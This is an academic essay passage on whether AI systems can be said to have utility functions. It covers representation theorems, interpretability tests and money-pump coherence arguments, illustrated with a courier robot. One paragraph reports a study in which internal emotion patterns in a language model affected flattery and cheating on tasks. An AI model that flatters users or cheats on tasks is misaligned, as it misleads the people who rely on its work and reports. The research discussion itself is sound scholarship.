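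The robot's choices might depend on arrival time, rain and battery charge, and an analyst could fit a utility to each of a thousand combinations. If Thoma is right, engineers should not expect to find a thousand stored values. But they might find three quantities that the network combines as needed, and these could still cause its choices. Her argument therefore gives engineers a reason to look for something coarser than the fitted function, but leaves open whether they will find it.

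### The same preferences from different beliefs

Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that even complete knowledge of an agent's preferences does not settle how its beliefs and values produce them. He started with an agent whose preferences maximise expected utility for some probabilities p and utilities u. He then replaced every probability with a new degree of belief:

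b = 9p + 1

An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. These numbers don't behave like probabilities. On a weekday, the robot's chances of an early and a late parcel in the centre are 0.6 and 0.4, which become 6.4 and 4.6. One of the two events is certain to happen, so their numbers should add up to 10, but they add up to 11.

Zynda changed the decision rule to match. The agent multiplies each utility by b, rather than by a probability, and then subtracts the utility once. Since b × u − u = 9 × p × u, each option's total is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. With utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 for early, on-time and late parcels, the centre scores 6.4 × 1 − 1 = 5.4 on a weekday. The ring road, which is certain to be on time, scores 10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75. The robot takes the ring road, as it did under the ordinary rule.

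Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but only on the assumption that the agent has probabilities and maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, many other degrees of belief fit the agent's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give an extreme example, 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is the probability from Savage's theorem. It assigns −1 to an impossible event, 0 to one with an even chance, 8 to one with a 90% chance and infinity to a certain one. It ranks events in the same order as p but breaks every axiom of probability.

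They conclude that being representable as an expected utility maximiser is different from being one. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't a bank teller. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do so, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his state of mind.

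To draw a conclusion about Holmes's mind from the theorem, we need the premise that whenever preferences have a unique expected utility representation, that representation describes the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about this premise. If it is an empirical claim, it lacks support, because the evidence suggests that people's preferences violate the axioms and nobody has studied agents whose preferences satisfy them. If it is a definition of "belief" and "desire", we need a reason to think that the newly defined words refer to the states we were asking about.

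The first horn is less damaging for machines. Engineers could build or train small systems whose preferences satisfy the axioms over a limited set of options, then inspect them to see how often the utility representation matches the internal mechanism. The premise would then concern agents that people have observed, though the result might not carry over to larger systems.

### When two representations are equivalent

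Zynda suggested that p and b might be two notations for one state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. All such representations seem to have in common only the order in which an agent ranks events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this order isn't enough. People hesitate less over a bet when one event is much likelier than the other, and a ranking doesn't show how much likelier it is.

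In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott offers a way to keep both the equivalence and the "much". We usually represent length so that joining two rods end to end corresponds to adding their numbers. We could instead represent a length of x metres by 10 to the power x. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then get 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get 100,000 for the joined rod. The rods would be the same, and one would still be half as long again as the other, though we would have to express that fact differently. We would also have to rewrite physical laws that mention length. Elliott thinks Zynda did the same to belief by changing the numbers and rewriting the decision rule to suit them.

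But Elliott counts representations of the same preferences as equivalent only if three conditions hold. It must still be possible to combine any admissible beliefs with any admissible utilities. A fixed one-to-one rule must convert each old number into a new one. And corresponding beliefs and utilities must yield the same preferences. Zynda's version satisfies all three, since b = 9p + 1 converts every probability and the utilities don't change.

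The original robot thinks light traffic in the centre, which makes a parcel arrive early, has a 60% chance, and heavy traffic, which makes it late, has a 40% chance. A new robot gives each a 50% chance, but its utilities depend on the traffic. It multiplies the original utility of every outcome by 1.2 in light traffic and by 0.8 in heavy traffic. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the centre and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 for the ring road. The original robot gets the same figures, and the two robots agree about every other option that depends on the traffic. But the original utility of an on-time parcel, 0.75, becomes 0.9 in light traffic and 0.6 in heavy traffic, so no single rule converts one robot's utilities into the other's. On Elliott's account, the two robots have different inner states.

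The difference can affect what they do. Suppose a forecast leads both robots to believe that light traffic has a 70% chance. The original robot still takes the ring road, which has an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.70 for the centre. The new robot takes the centre, by 0.84 to 0.81. A defender of the as-if reading can correctly reply that responses to forecasts are also behaviour, and that a large enough record would include them. But an engineer who knew the robots' beliefs and values could predict the different choices before anyone issued a forecast.

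Elliott's account also bears on how to search a network for probabilities and utilities. A network might maximise expected utility while representing probabilities on a logarithmic scale and adding where the textbook formula multiplies. Engineers who looked only for numbers between 0 and 1 would miss these probabilities. They need to check how the quantities combine and affect choices.

### Interpreting a system from outside

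Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between a summary of choices and an inner state. In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by asking what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and then what it would be rational for it to do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. Such attributions can be wrong, so they are more than a way of speaking, but they don't require the system to store a value for each outcome.

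McGregor and colleagues' formal version of the intentional stance applies to stochastic processes, which are systems whose outputs may be partly random. Every such system permits at least one attribution, so having one can't distinguish a chess program from a stone. Dennett's view therefore has to rest on how much the attribution improves our predictions of the system.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person, including how she would behave in any circumstances, determine what she believes, wants and means. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires were inner states with characteristic causes and effects, and that decision theory systematised what common sense already says about them. An interpreter could therefore look for beliefs and desires under which her choices maximise expected utility and her beliefs are reasonable given her evidence.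 Donald Davidson proposed a related method that starts from which sentences a person would prefer to be true.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that an interpreter who relies on the existing representation theorems faces a trilemma:

- Underdetermination: the preferences fit several incompatible sets of beliefs.
- Inapplicability: the axioms are so demanding that no ordinary person comes close to satisfying them.
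- Inaccessibility: the theorem needs information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts alone.

Both Lewis and Davidson used Jeffrey's theory, in which preferences can leave beliefs underdetermined, just as the robot's preferences didn't settle whether it expected to be late. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, a person's preferences may not settle whether she thinks "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" is more likely than the same sentence about Copenhagen.

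Savage's theorem removes this problem, but it requires preferences over impossible acts. These include, for any outcome, an act that yields that outcome in every state of the world. Later work reduced the requirement to two such acts, but even one is a problem for someone who thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, because the act would have to produce the same outcome whether humanity died soon or survived for another 200,000 years.

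Other repairs rely on facts that are inaccessible to an interpreter. Joyce's adds judgements about which propositions are likelier, which an interpreter can't derive from preferences. Richard Bradley's adds preferences over conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to offer a choice that would reveal her preference between the conditionals.

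The trilemma is serious for Lewis and Davidson because they needed the physical facts, together with principles knowable in advance, to guarantee the right interpretation. Engineers don't need a guarantee, so they can guess that a certain pattern of activity in the network represents the chance of light traffic, then test the guess by showing the network different roads. If the guess passes these tests, the pattern supplies the kind of information that Joyce's method requires. The trilemma therefore gives engineers a reason to look inside the network instead of collecting more choices of the same kind.

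### What would show that a network has an internal utility

The claim that a network has utility as an inner state requires a quantity that engineers can decode, that the network uses across tasks, and that changes the network's choices as predicted when it is altered. Decoding means reading a value for each outcome from the network's activity, including outcomes that the engineers did not use to develop the method. Decoding alone isn't sufficient, because a network may carry information that doesn't affect what it does.

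Suppose engineers decode values of 1 for an early parcel, 0.75 for an on-time one and 0 for a late one, and the centre is worth 0.6 on weekdays. If they lower the on-time value to 0.65, the robot should keep taking the ring road, but if they lower it to 0.5, the robot should switch to the centre. When the alternative is certain to be on time, it should then also accept any road with a 55% chance of an early parcel and reject one with a 45% chance. Adding the same amount to all three values should change nothing. Random damage to the network might alter the robot's route but would be unlikely to produce this whole pattern.

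The engineers must also rule out having changed a belief. Lowering the network's estimate of the chance of light traffic would keep the robot out of the centre on Sundays, just as lowering the value of an early parcel would. A change to a value should leave the network's predictions of arrival times unchanged, and it should also affect other tasks, such as which parcels the robot loads first. If the edit affects only one junction, the engineers have probably found part of a driving habit.

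Recent studies meet parts of this standard. Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered a map and plans, but not values. In *Utility Engineering*, probes of a language model's internal activity predict the utilities fitted to its answers, but this doesn't show that the model uses those utilities. Altering Buchanan and Foster's token scores does change the model's choices, but that test is too easy to pass, because raising the score for "A" makes the model choose "A" more often whatever the score represents.

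In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They decoded the agent's planned routes for itself and the boxes. When they altered its internal activity to represent different routes, its moves changed accordingly. This is good causal evidence for an internal plan in one game, but it doesn't show how the agent would trade one outcome against another.

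Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to values. It reports patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. These patterns predicted which of two activities the model would prefer, and strengthening a positive emotion's pattern while the model read an option made it favour that option more. The patterns also affected other behaviour, including flattery and cheating on tasks, so they could work more like a mood than like a value attached to a particular outcome. The choices were between activities, not lotteries, so they can support a ranking but not expected utility. To test for expected utility, researchers would have to attach probabilities to the options, alter the decoded value of one outcome, and check whether the odds at which the model switches its choice move by the predicted amount.

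## Approximate fit and limited range

No physical system satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory exactly. The courier robot's camera sometimes mistakes a wet road for a dry one, and its steering slips. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also covers so many lotteries that the robot's choices among them will almost certainly be inconsistent somewhere. "The robot has a utility function" is therefore false if taken literally, much as "the Earth is a sphere" is. Navigators still found their way with spherical globes, so we need to ask when a false description leads to true conclusions.

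### Which simplifications we can remove

A block on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at g × sin 30°, or 4.9 metres per second squared. Real slopes have friction, and including it changes the acceleration to g × (sin 30° − μ cos 30°), where μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. If μ is 0.05, the acceleration is about 4.5. We could also add air resistance. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), calls this Galilean idealisation, in which modellers distort the target to make the calculation manageable and expect to remove the distortions later.

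Other simplifications can't be removed in this way. Roussos's *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (2021) repeats Paul Teller's example of two models of water. A model of waves treats water as a continuous, incompressible medium, while a model of how ink spreads treats it as a collection of moving particles. Even after we correct the wave model for viscosity, it contains no particles. Weisberg also recognises the practice of building several conflicting models, and holds that scientists who do this need not expect a single best model to replace them.

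Attributing a utility function involves both kinds of simplification. If the robot sometimes slips, we can add a rate of random error. If it misjudges the traffic, we can replace the official statistics with its own estimates. But if it has a preferential gap between two outcomes, adjusting the numbers won't help, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. We would have to give each outcome a range of values or use several utility functions at once, and then "the robot's utility function" would no longer refer to a single function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people showed such gaps, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences.

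A more capable robot might not come any closer to satisfying Completeness. Colyvan (2013) argues that many supposed norms of rationality are only simplifications that make theorizing easier, like the assumption that fluids can't be compressed. If Completeness is one of these, a system that violates it needn't have a defect that better training would fix.

Roussos judges a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose, and holds that its purpose and idealisations together limit where its results apply. Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, likewise holds that every model includes a domain of applicability, along with a formal framework and an interpretation. For the robot, expected utility theory is the framework, and the bridge principle supplies the interpretation and the domain.

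Nancy Cartwright gave a reason to expect narrow domains. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argued that the fundamental laws are strictly true only of the simplified objects in physicists' models. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she added that laws hold where a stable arrangement of parts works without outside interference, and that people usually have to build such arrangements. Mechanics accurately predicts how a steel ball falls in a vacuum tube, but, in an example she took from Otto Neurath, it gives no usable prediction of where a banknote will land when wind sweeps it across a square.

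Many physicists would reply that mechanics governs the banknote too, and that the calculation is too hard. They have much independent evidence for mechanics, but nobody has comparable evidence that a language model weighs utilities whenever it acts. A choice experiment is also the kind of arrangement Cartwright describes, because it presents two options, requires a short answer and prevents interruptions. If a model's choices fit a utility function in such an experiment, the arrangement may be part of the reason.

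### Where the misfits fall

Suppose the engineers list 100 outcomes and fit a utility function that correctly predicts the robot's choice in 95% of pairs. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the function gets about 248 of them wrong.

All of these misfits could be near-ties, since the ranking contains 294 pairs of outcomes that are at most three places apart. The function might then misorder a parcel that is four minutes late and one that is five minutes late, and an engineer who relied on it would lose very little. But the function could also misorder two outcomes relative to each of the other 98 and still be 96% accurate, because that makes only 196 misfits. If the two outcomes are hitting a pedestrian and running a red light, the function could put both at the bottom of its ranking while the robot picks them over everything else.

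An accuracy figure doesn't show this difference because it counts every pair equally. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure for purchases that accounts for the size of a mistake. In the battery example, the robot failed Afriat's test because on each day it used 10 units of charge when the other day's deliveries would have taken only 8. The contradiction disappears if we allow the robot to waste a fifth of its charge, so it scores 0.8 out of 1. This score is more informative than a bare failure, but it measures only wasted charge, and an engineer may care more about collisions.

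High accuracy doesn't single out one function either. Suppose 45 of the 100 outcomes fall into three groups of 15, in which the robot leaves the parcel at the door, with a neighbour or in a locker. It picks any door outcome over any neighbour outcome, any neighbour outcome over any locker outcome, and any locker outcome over any door outcome. It ranks the other 55 outcomes below these, and its remaining choices are consistent. Every ranking must get at least 15 × 15 = 225 pairs wrong. Three rankings get only 225 wrong, so each is just over 95% accurate, but each puts a different group at the top. The robot nearly satisfies Transitivity, if we count by pairs, but we can't tell from the best fit where it most wants to leave a parcel.

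When choices involve lotteries, a tiny departure from the axioms can greatly change the inferred utility. Suppose an early parcel has utility 1 and an on-time parcel 0.75. To find the utility of a collision, engineers offer the robot either an on-time delivery or a gamble that ends in a collision with probability p and an early delivery otherwise. At the p where the robot switches, 0.75 = (1 − p) × 1 + p × u(collision), so u(collision) = 1 − 0.25/p. Switching at p = 0.001 gives a utility of −249, while switching at p = 0.002 gives −124. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore makes a collision seem half as bad, and engineers would have to use such small probabilities to measure the utility of rare disasters.

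Researchers often treat misfits as random noise. The most common noise model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, is the softmax rule with expected utilities as the scores. It implies that mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows. If the inverse temperature is 10, the robot picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Engineers can check whether the misfits cluster among near-ties. If they do, the noise model may be right, but if the robot keeps choosing outcomes that the function ranks far lower, something other than this noise is causing the misfits.

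Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's departures from the theory are often systematic. People respond to how someone words a choice, fix on the first number they hear, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Asking more questions reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. An engineer who always puts the safe option first in her questions could fit a very precise utility function to the effect of her own wording.

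### Savage's small worlds

Savage recognised that his theory was an idealisation. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), he imagined a person who decides once how to live, settling in advance what she will do in every possible circumstance. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect this of real people, who can't even plan a picnic that way. They have to work with what he called small worlds, simplified decisions with few states and outcomes.

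His example is Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Each option is a gamble over more detailed outcomes, though it looks like a certain outcome. The convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he won't want either car if illness in the family leaves him short of money. An option's utility is an average of the utilities of its detailed outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

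Such an average can change even if the chooser's values don't. Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 1.2 to an early parcel that arrives dry and 0.2 to an early parcel that arrives wet. In the training town, 80% of early parcels arrive dry, so "early" has a utility of 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. In a rainier town, only half arrive dry, so the utility of "early" falls to 0.7. If the ring road there runs through tunnels, on-time parcels stay dry and keep their utility of 0.75. The robot now prefers on-time parcels to early ones, which an analyst who knows only the coarse outcomes would see as a reversal of its preference.

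Savage proved that, if a small world satisfies his axioms, these averages always work as utilities within it. He found this somewhat surprising, because the probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose another robot thinks rain has an even chance, and that the gap in utility between early and late is 2 in the rain, when customers are waiting outside, and 1 in dry weather. Engineers who don't know this offer it a bet that yields an early parcel if it rains and a late one otherwise. They find that the robot considers the bet exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of an early parcel whatever the weather, and infer that it gives rain a probability of 2/3. In general, the apparent probability of an event B is

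Q(B) = P(B) × (average gap if B happens) / (average gap overall)

which here is 0.5 × 2 / 1.5. The engineers have mistaken part of the robot's concern about wet customers for a belief about the weather.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if it yields the right probabilities as well as the right utilities. He could not find a practical test for a microcosm that did not rely on knowledge of the full decision. He was most confident about lotteries with numbered tickets drawn from a drum, since the number drawn usually affects a person's life only through the prize.

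Joyce later reformulated the theory so that an option's expected utility does not depend on how we divide up the states, as the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* explains. Coarse and detailed calculations therefore agree when both use the right averages, but an average from the training town may still be wrong for the rainy one.

### From test questions to long tasks

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, held that people construct small worlds, and that an expected utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The comparison tends to be good for a test question that states the odds and the prizes, and much worse for a job that lasts a month.

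Suppose researchers ask a language model hundreds of questions about customer service, and it consistently prefers "the customer gets a refund" to "the customer gets a late parcel". A firm then lets the model handle its accounts for a month. The test questions left the details open, and the model may have answered as though each refund were small and each customer honest. During the month it faces large claims, fraud and a shrinking budget. "Refund" now covers a different mix of cases, so the utility from the test may no longer apply, just as the robot's utility for "early" did not apply in the rainier town.

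Researchers can investigate this by asking the model separately about refunds to honest customers, refunds to suspected fraudsters and refunds that exhaust the budget, and fitting a utility to each. If the average of these utilities, weighted by plausible frequencies, matches the utility for plain "refund", the researchers can recalculate the average for the firm's actual mix of customers. If it doesn't match, the model's answer to the short question reflected something other than an average over these cases, and its utility for "refund" gives little guidance about the month's work.

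Some events in a long task may have no counterpart in the questions used to fit a utility function. The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* identifies three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit Savage's small worlds: the chooser may be unable to settle on a single set of probabilities, may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, or may have left out some possible states. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, examine when a decision-maker whose awareness is still growing has an adequate small world for a particular decision. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to agents that refine their values. If a model refined its values halfway through the task, a function fitted to its earlier answers might not predict its later decisions.

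Errors can also accumulate over a long sequence of decisions. If a function is right about 95% of single decisions and its errors are independent, it has only an 8% chance of predicting 50 decisions in a row correctly. The function may still predict the result without predicting every step. For example, a robot that misses a turn can find another way and still deliver the parcel on time.

In other tasks, a small error grows. Roussos's example of a scientific model predicts the number of fish in a pond. Next week's population is 4N(1 − N), where N is this week's population, and both are fractions of the most the pond can hold. Suppose the equation is exactly right, the pond can hold 1,000 fish, and a biologist counts 301 when there are 300. After ten weeks she will predict about 620 fish when there are only about 43. A negotiation may also magnify small departures, because each message affects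 the reply, while a delivery round with fixed addresses tends to correct them. A utility function that predicts single decisions equally well in both tasks could therefore predict the outcome of the delivery round but not that of the negotiation.

### When maximising is too hard

Even with perfect sensors and fixed values, a system may be unable to find the option that its utility function ranks highest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing the economist Modibo Camara, note that many utility functions are intractable to maximise and some are intractable even to compute. In their example, someone prefers road networks that contain a sufficiently cheap round trip through a set of cities. To find out whether she prefers one network to another, she has to solve the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the cheapest such trip. Twenty stops can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion orders.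 Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but nobody has found one that is fast on every large map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Storage is also a limit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 independent yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2^50 ways, more than a quadrillion, and in general each combination needs its own probability and utility. If the robot cares about only 20 of the questions and the value of each answer adds to the total, 40 numbers are enough to store its utilities. Any finite machine needs shortcuts like this, and they restrict what it can value. For example, a robot that adds up a separate value for each parcel can't account for a lamp in one parcel being useless without the plug in another.

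Defenders of the as-if reading can reply that a system can maximise expected utility without calculating it. The same textbook notes that habits, plans and rules of thumb can all do this with little computation. Savage chose to pretend that deliberation takes no time or effort, because he suspected that treating calculation as another act to decide on would lead to an endless regress. The defenders' reply works when a fast method finds the best option, as when the robot takes the ring road every weekday out of habit. But if a problem is intractable, always making the right choice would amount to solving it, which no fast system could do, whatever happened inside it. The difficulty therefore affects the as-if reading as well as the inner-state reading.

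Planning shortcuts can also distort the utility function we infer. Suppose the robot is on a straight road with stops 1 km east, 3 km east and 2 km west, and it always drives to the nearest remaining stop. It goes east first and covers 8 km, although going west first would take only 7. An analyst who assumes perfect planning might conclude that the robot values reaching a nearby stop soon, when it might instead value a short trip and plan badly.

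Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting people's mistakes as a reasonable use of limited computing resources, and giving more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. They think this may help separate goals from planning errors where a preference for simplicity can't. Engineers could apply the idea to the robot by giving it more time to plan. If it then goes west first, that is evidence that it values a short trip. If it keeps going east, either it values nearby stops or its planning method can't use the extra time, and the engineers would have to look inside the robot to find out which.

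### Frictionless planes

Defenders of ideal agents often compare them to frictionless planes. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this defence, a model without friction may describe something physically impossible and still show how force, mass and acceleration are related. A model of an agent with unlimited memory and computing power might similarly show how goals, beliefs and choices are related. The entry also gives the objection that physicists go on to refine their introductory models, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

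The comparison holds only if the omitted factor is small enough for the prediction being made, or if we know how to correct for it. When μ was 0.05, leaving out friction made the acceleration about 9% too high. If μ is 0.6, a block at rest on the same slope doesn't move at all, but the frictionless model predicts that it slides. Physicists can calculate that this failure occurs on a 30-degree slope whenever μ is above about 0.58.

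Chess is a case closer to choice. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* infers that two ideal agents who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. No real players behave like this, so the ideal model is useless for predicting openings. But computers have produced tables of the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, leaving aside castling. A program that consults these tables never gives up a win or a draw in these positions, as the ideal model predicts.

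Engineers can test whether errors explain the mismatch between the robot's choices and the utility function by reducing each source of error in turn. They could switch off the random exploration, correct the traffic data and allow more time for planning, then check whether the choices move towards those the function predicts. If they do, and the remaining errors are small, the function is a good guide to the robot's choices under those conditions. If the choices settle somewhere else, the function is wrong.

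## The argument from avoiding sure losses

Some AI safety researchers argue that any sufficiently capable system will behave as an expected utility maximiser. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, is that a system that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept deals that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a capable system won't do this. If they are right, we could attribute a utility function to a capable system before examining it, and the pressure to avoid such losses would serve as a bridge principle.

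### Trading in circles

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that expected utility can represent any system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources for no gain. In his example, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

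Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, using an example of circular preferences over pizza toppings. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with a slice of mushroom, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps for onion and back to mushroom. She ends up with the slice she started with and a penny less, so keeping the slice dominates her strategy.

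This money pump also works on the courier robot that picks early delivery (E) over on-time delivery (T), on-time over late (L), and late over early. Suppose it has a slot for an on-time delivery and 10 units of battery charge. Each swap uses 1 unit, which is too little to change any of these preferences. The robot swaps T for E, E for L, and L for T. It now has the same slot and 7 units of charge, and two more rounds would leave it with 1.

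A robot that looked ahead could avoid this loss if it knew that refusing a swap ends the trading. It could work out that accepting the second swap would lead it to accept the third and finish with T and 7 units, so it would stop after the first swap, with E and 9 units.

In 2020 Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against agents that look ahead. In a version for the robot, it can first spend 1 unit of charge to get E. If it declines, it can take T, and if it declines again, it can choose between L and E. These later options use no charge. The robot reasons backwards from the last choice. There it would choose L over E, so at the second step it would take T rather than end up with L. At the first step, it therefore spends the charge to get E rather than T. But it could have had E without spending any charge by declining twice and then choosing E.

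Arbital uses a fruit-trading example to get from preference rankings to numbers. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. She lost apples because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. If she had valued an orange at 3 apples throughout, she would have refused the first trade. A fixed exchange rate like this amounts to a utility function for fruit.

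For Independence, the essay adapts Allais's choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin is tossed, and such a person gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets either the certain million or the gamble, depending on how a switch is set. The switch starts on the certain million, which gives her a 50% chance of $1 million before the toss. She therefore pays a penny to set it to the gamble, which gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin then lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to turn the switch back. She would not have made the first payment if she had foreseen the second, so this pump also works only on people who don't look ahead.

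Yudkowsky presents these demonstrations as intuitive arguments for theorems, and he stresses that coherence doesn't determine what anyone should value. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He answers that a powerful machine's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice, so the machine will still look coherent to us. That may be true, but failing to find a money pump doesn't give us the machine's utility function, which we need to predict what the machine will do.

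### Bales's three premises

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the argument for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems roughly comparable to people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An agent is exploitable, in his sense, if its preferences would lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. He sets out three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, an agent that violates it is exploitable.
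- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable.
- Informativeness: knowing that such a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict its actions.

The first two premises, together with a representation theorem, imply that artificial general intelligence will behave as a maximiser. The third makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises but thinks each suggests a better argument.

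Exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for violations of Continuity. The robot described earlier prefers an on-time delivery to an early one with any chance of a collision. If it would also give up 1 unit of charge to be early instead of on time, then by Transitivity it would rather give up the unit and be early for certain than keep the unit and be early with any chance of a collision. It would therefore give up 1 unit to remove the chance of a collision, whether that chance is 10% or one in a billion.

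This seems extravagant, but the robot gets some safety for whoever it is protecting, so it has not suffered a sure loss. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable and doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid being one. For instance, a system that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it, however small.

We could drop Continuity and accept a theory that makes weaker predictions. Bales also suggests keeping it as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that violating it leads to losses. This simplification often does little harm. If the robot never faces a chance of collision below one in a billion, a large enough finite disutility for collisions will fit all its choices.

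Bales expects developers to work hard to make systems competent, and he grants that this will tend to make them less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them immune. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because they rarely lose much to money pumps, or because voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

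Immunity to money pumps is also less valuable than it seems. To pump the robot, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the delivery slots. That person could also cheat a perfectly coherent robot, for example by lying to it. And developers could spend the effort of removing cycles from its preferences on something else, such as teaching the system to reason better about money.

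A system that designs its own successor may even have a reason to leave a cycle in place. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, and the original system would think that it had paid for a worse outcome. Bales therefore settles for the weaker claim that development will push AI towards coherence, especially in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

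The expected utility model is informative only if we restrict the utility functions, perhaps to simple ones or to those that current training methods are likely to produce. To do this, we must already know a good deal about the system's goals, and Bales wonders whether this knowledge might be more informative than the model.

### A pump for Completeness

Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness succeeds for his purpose of modelling behaviour. Elliott Thornley (EJT) argues that it gives us little reason to expect complete preferences in advanced AI. Suppose the robot has a preferential gap between delivering a parcel early but wet (A) and late but dry (B). Making the wet delivery a minute later (A−) is slightly worse than A, but the robot still has no preference between A− and B.

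An engineer gives A to the robot and offers to exchange A for B. If the robot accepts, she offers to exchange B for A−. The robot knows about both offers in advance.

| First choice | Second choice | Result | Worse than an option it turned down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | None | A | No |
| Swap A for B | Keep B | B | No |
| Swap A for B | Swap B for A− | A− | Yes, worse than A |

Neither swap goes against the robot's preferences, but if the robot makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have had A. If it decided each swap by tossing a fair coin, it would make both a quarter of the time.

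EJT's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up A, the robot won't take A−, so it keeps B. It doesn't prefer A− to B, so it can follow the policy without acting against its preferences.

His proof that this is always so assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can work backwards from the end. Suppose an agent turns down A to reach a choice between X and Y, and the policy rules out X because X is worse than A. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

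The same policy could protect the robot with the cycle from a sure loss, but the robot would have to act against one of its preferences. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, it could decline to pay for E, decline T, and then take E for free. The policy rules out L once the robot has turned down T, even though the robot prefers L to E. The robot with a gap never has to act against a preference, so we can learn much more from pumps about cycles than about gaps.

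A commenter noticed that the policy goes wrong when the agent learns something between choices. Suppose the robot turns down a guaranteed on-time delivery for a good chance of an early one, and the centre then jams. Someone offers it a detour that would get the parcel there on time but scratched. The policy forbids the detour because a scratched parcel is worse than the on-time delivery the robot refused, so the robot has to deliver late. EJT therefore limited the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

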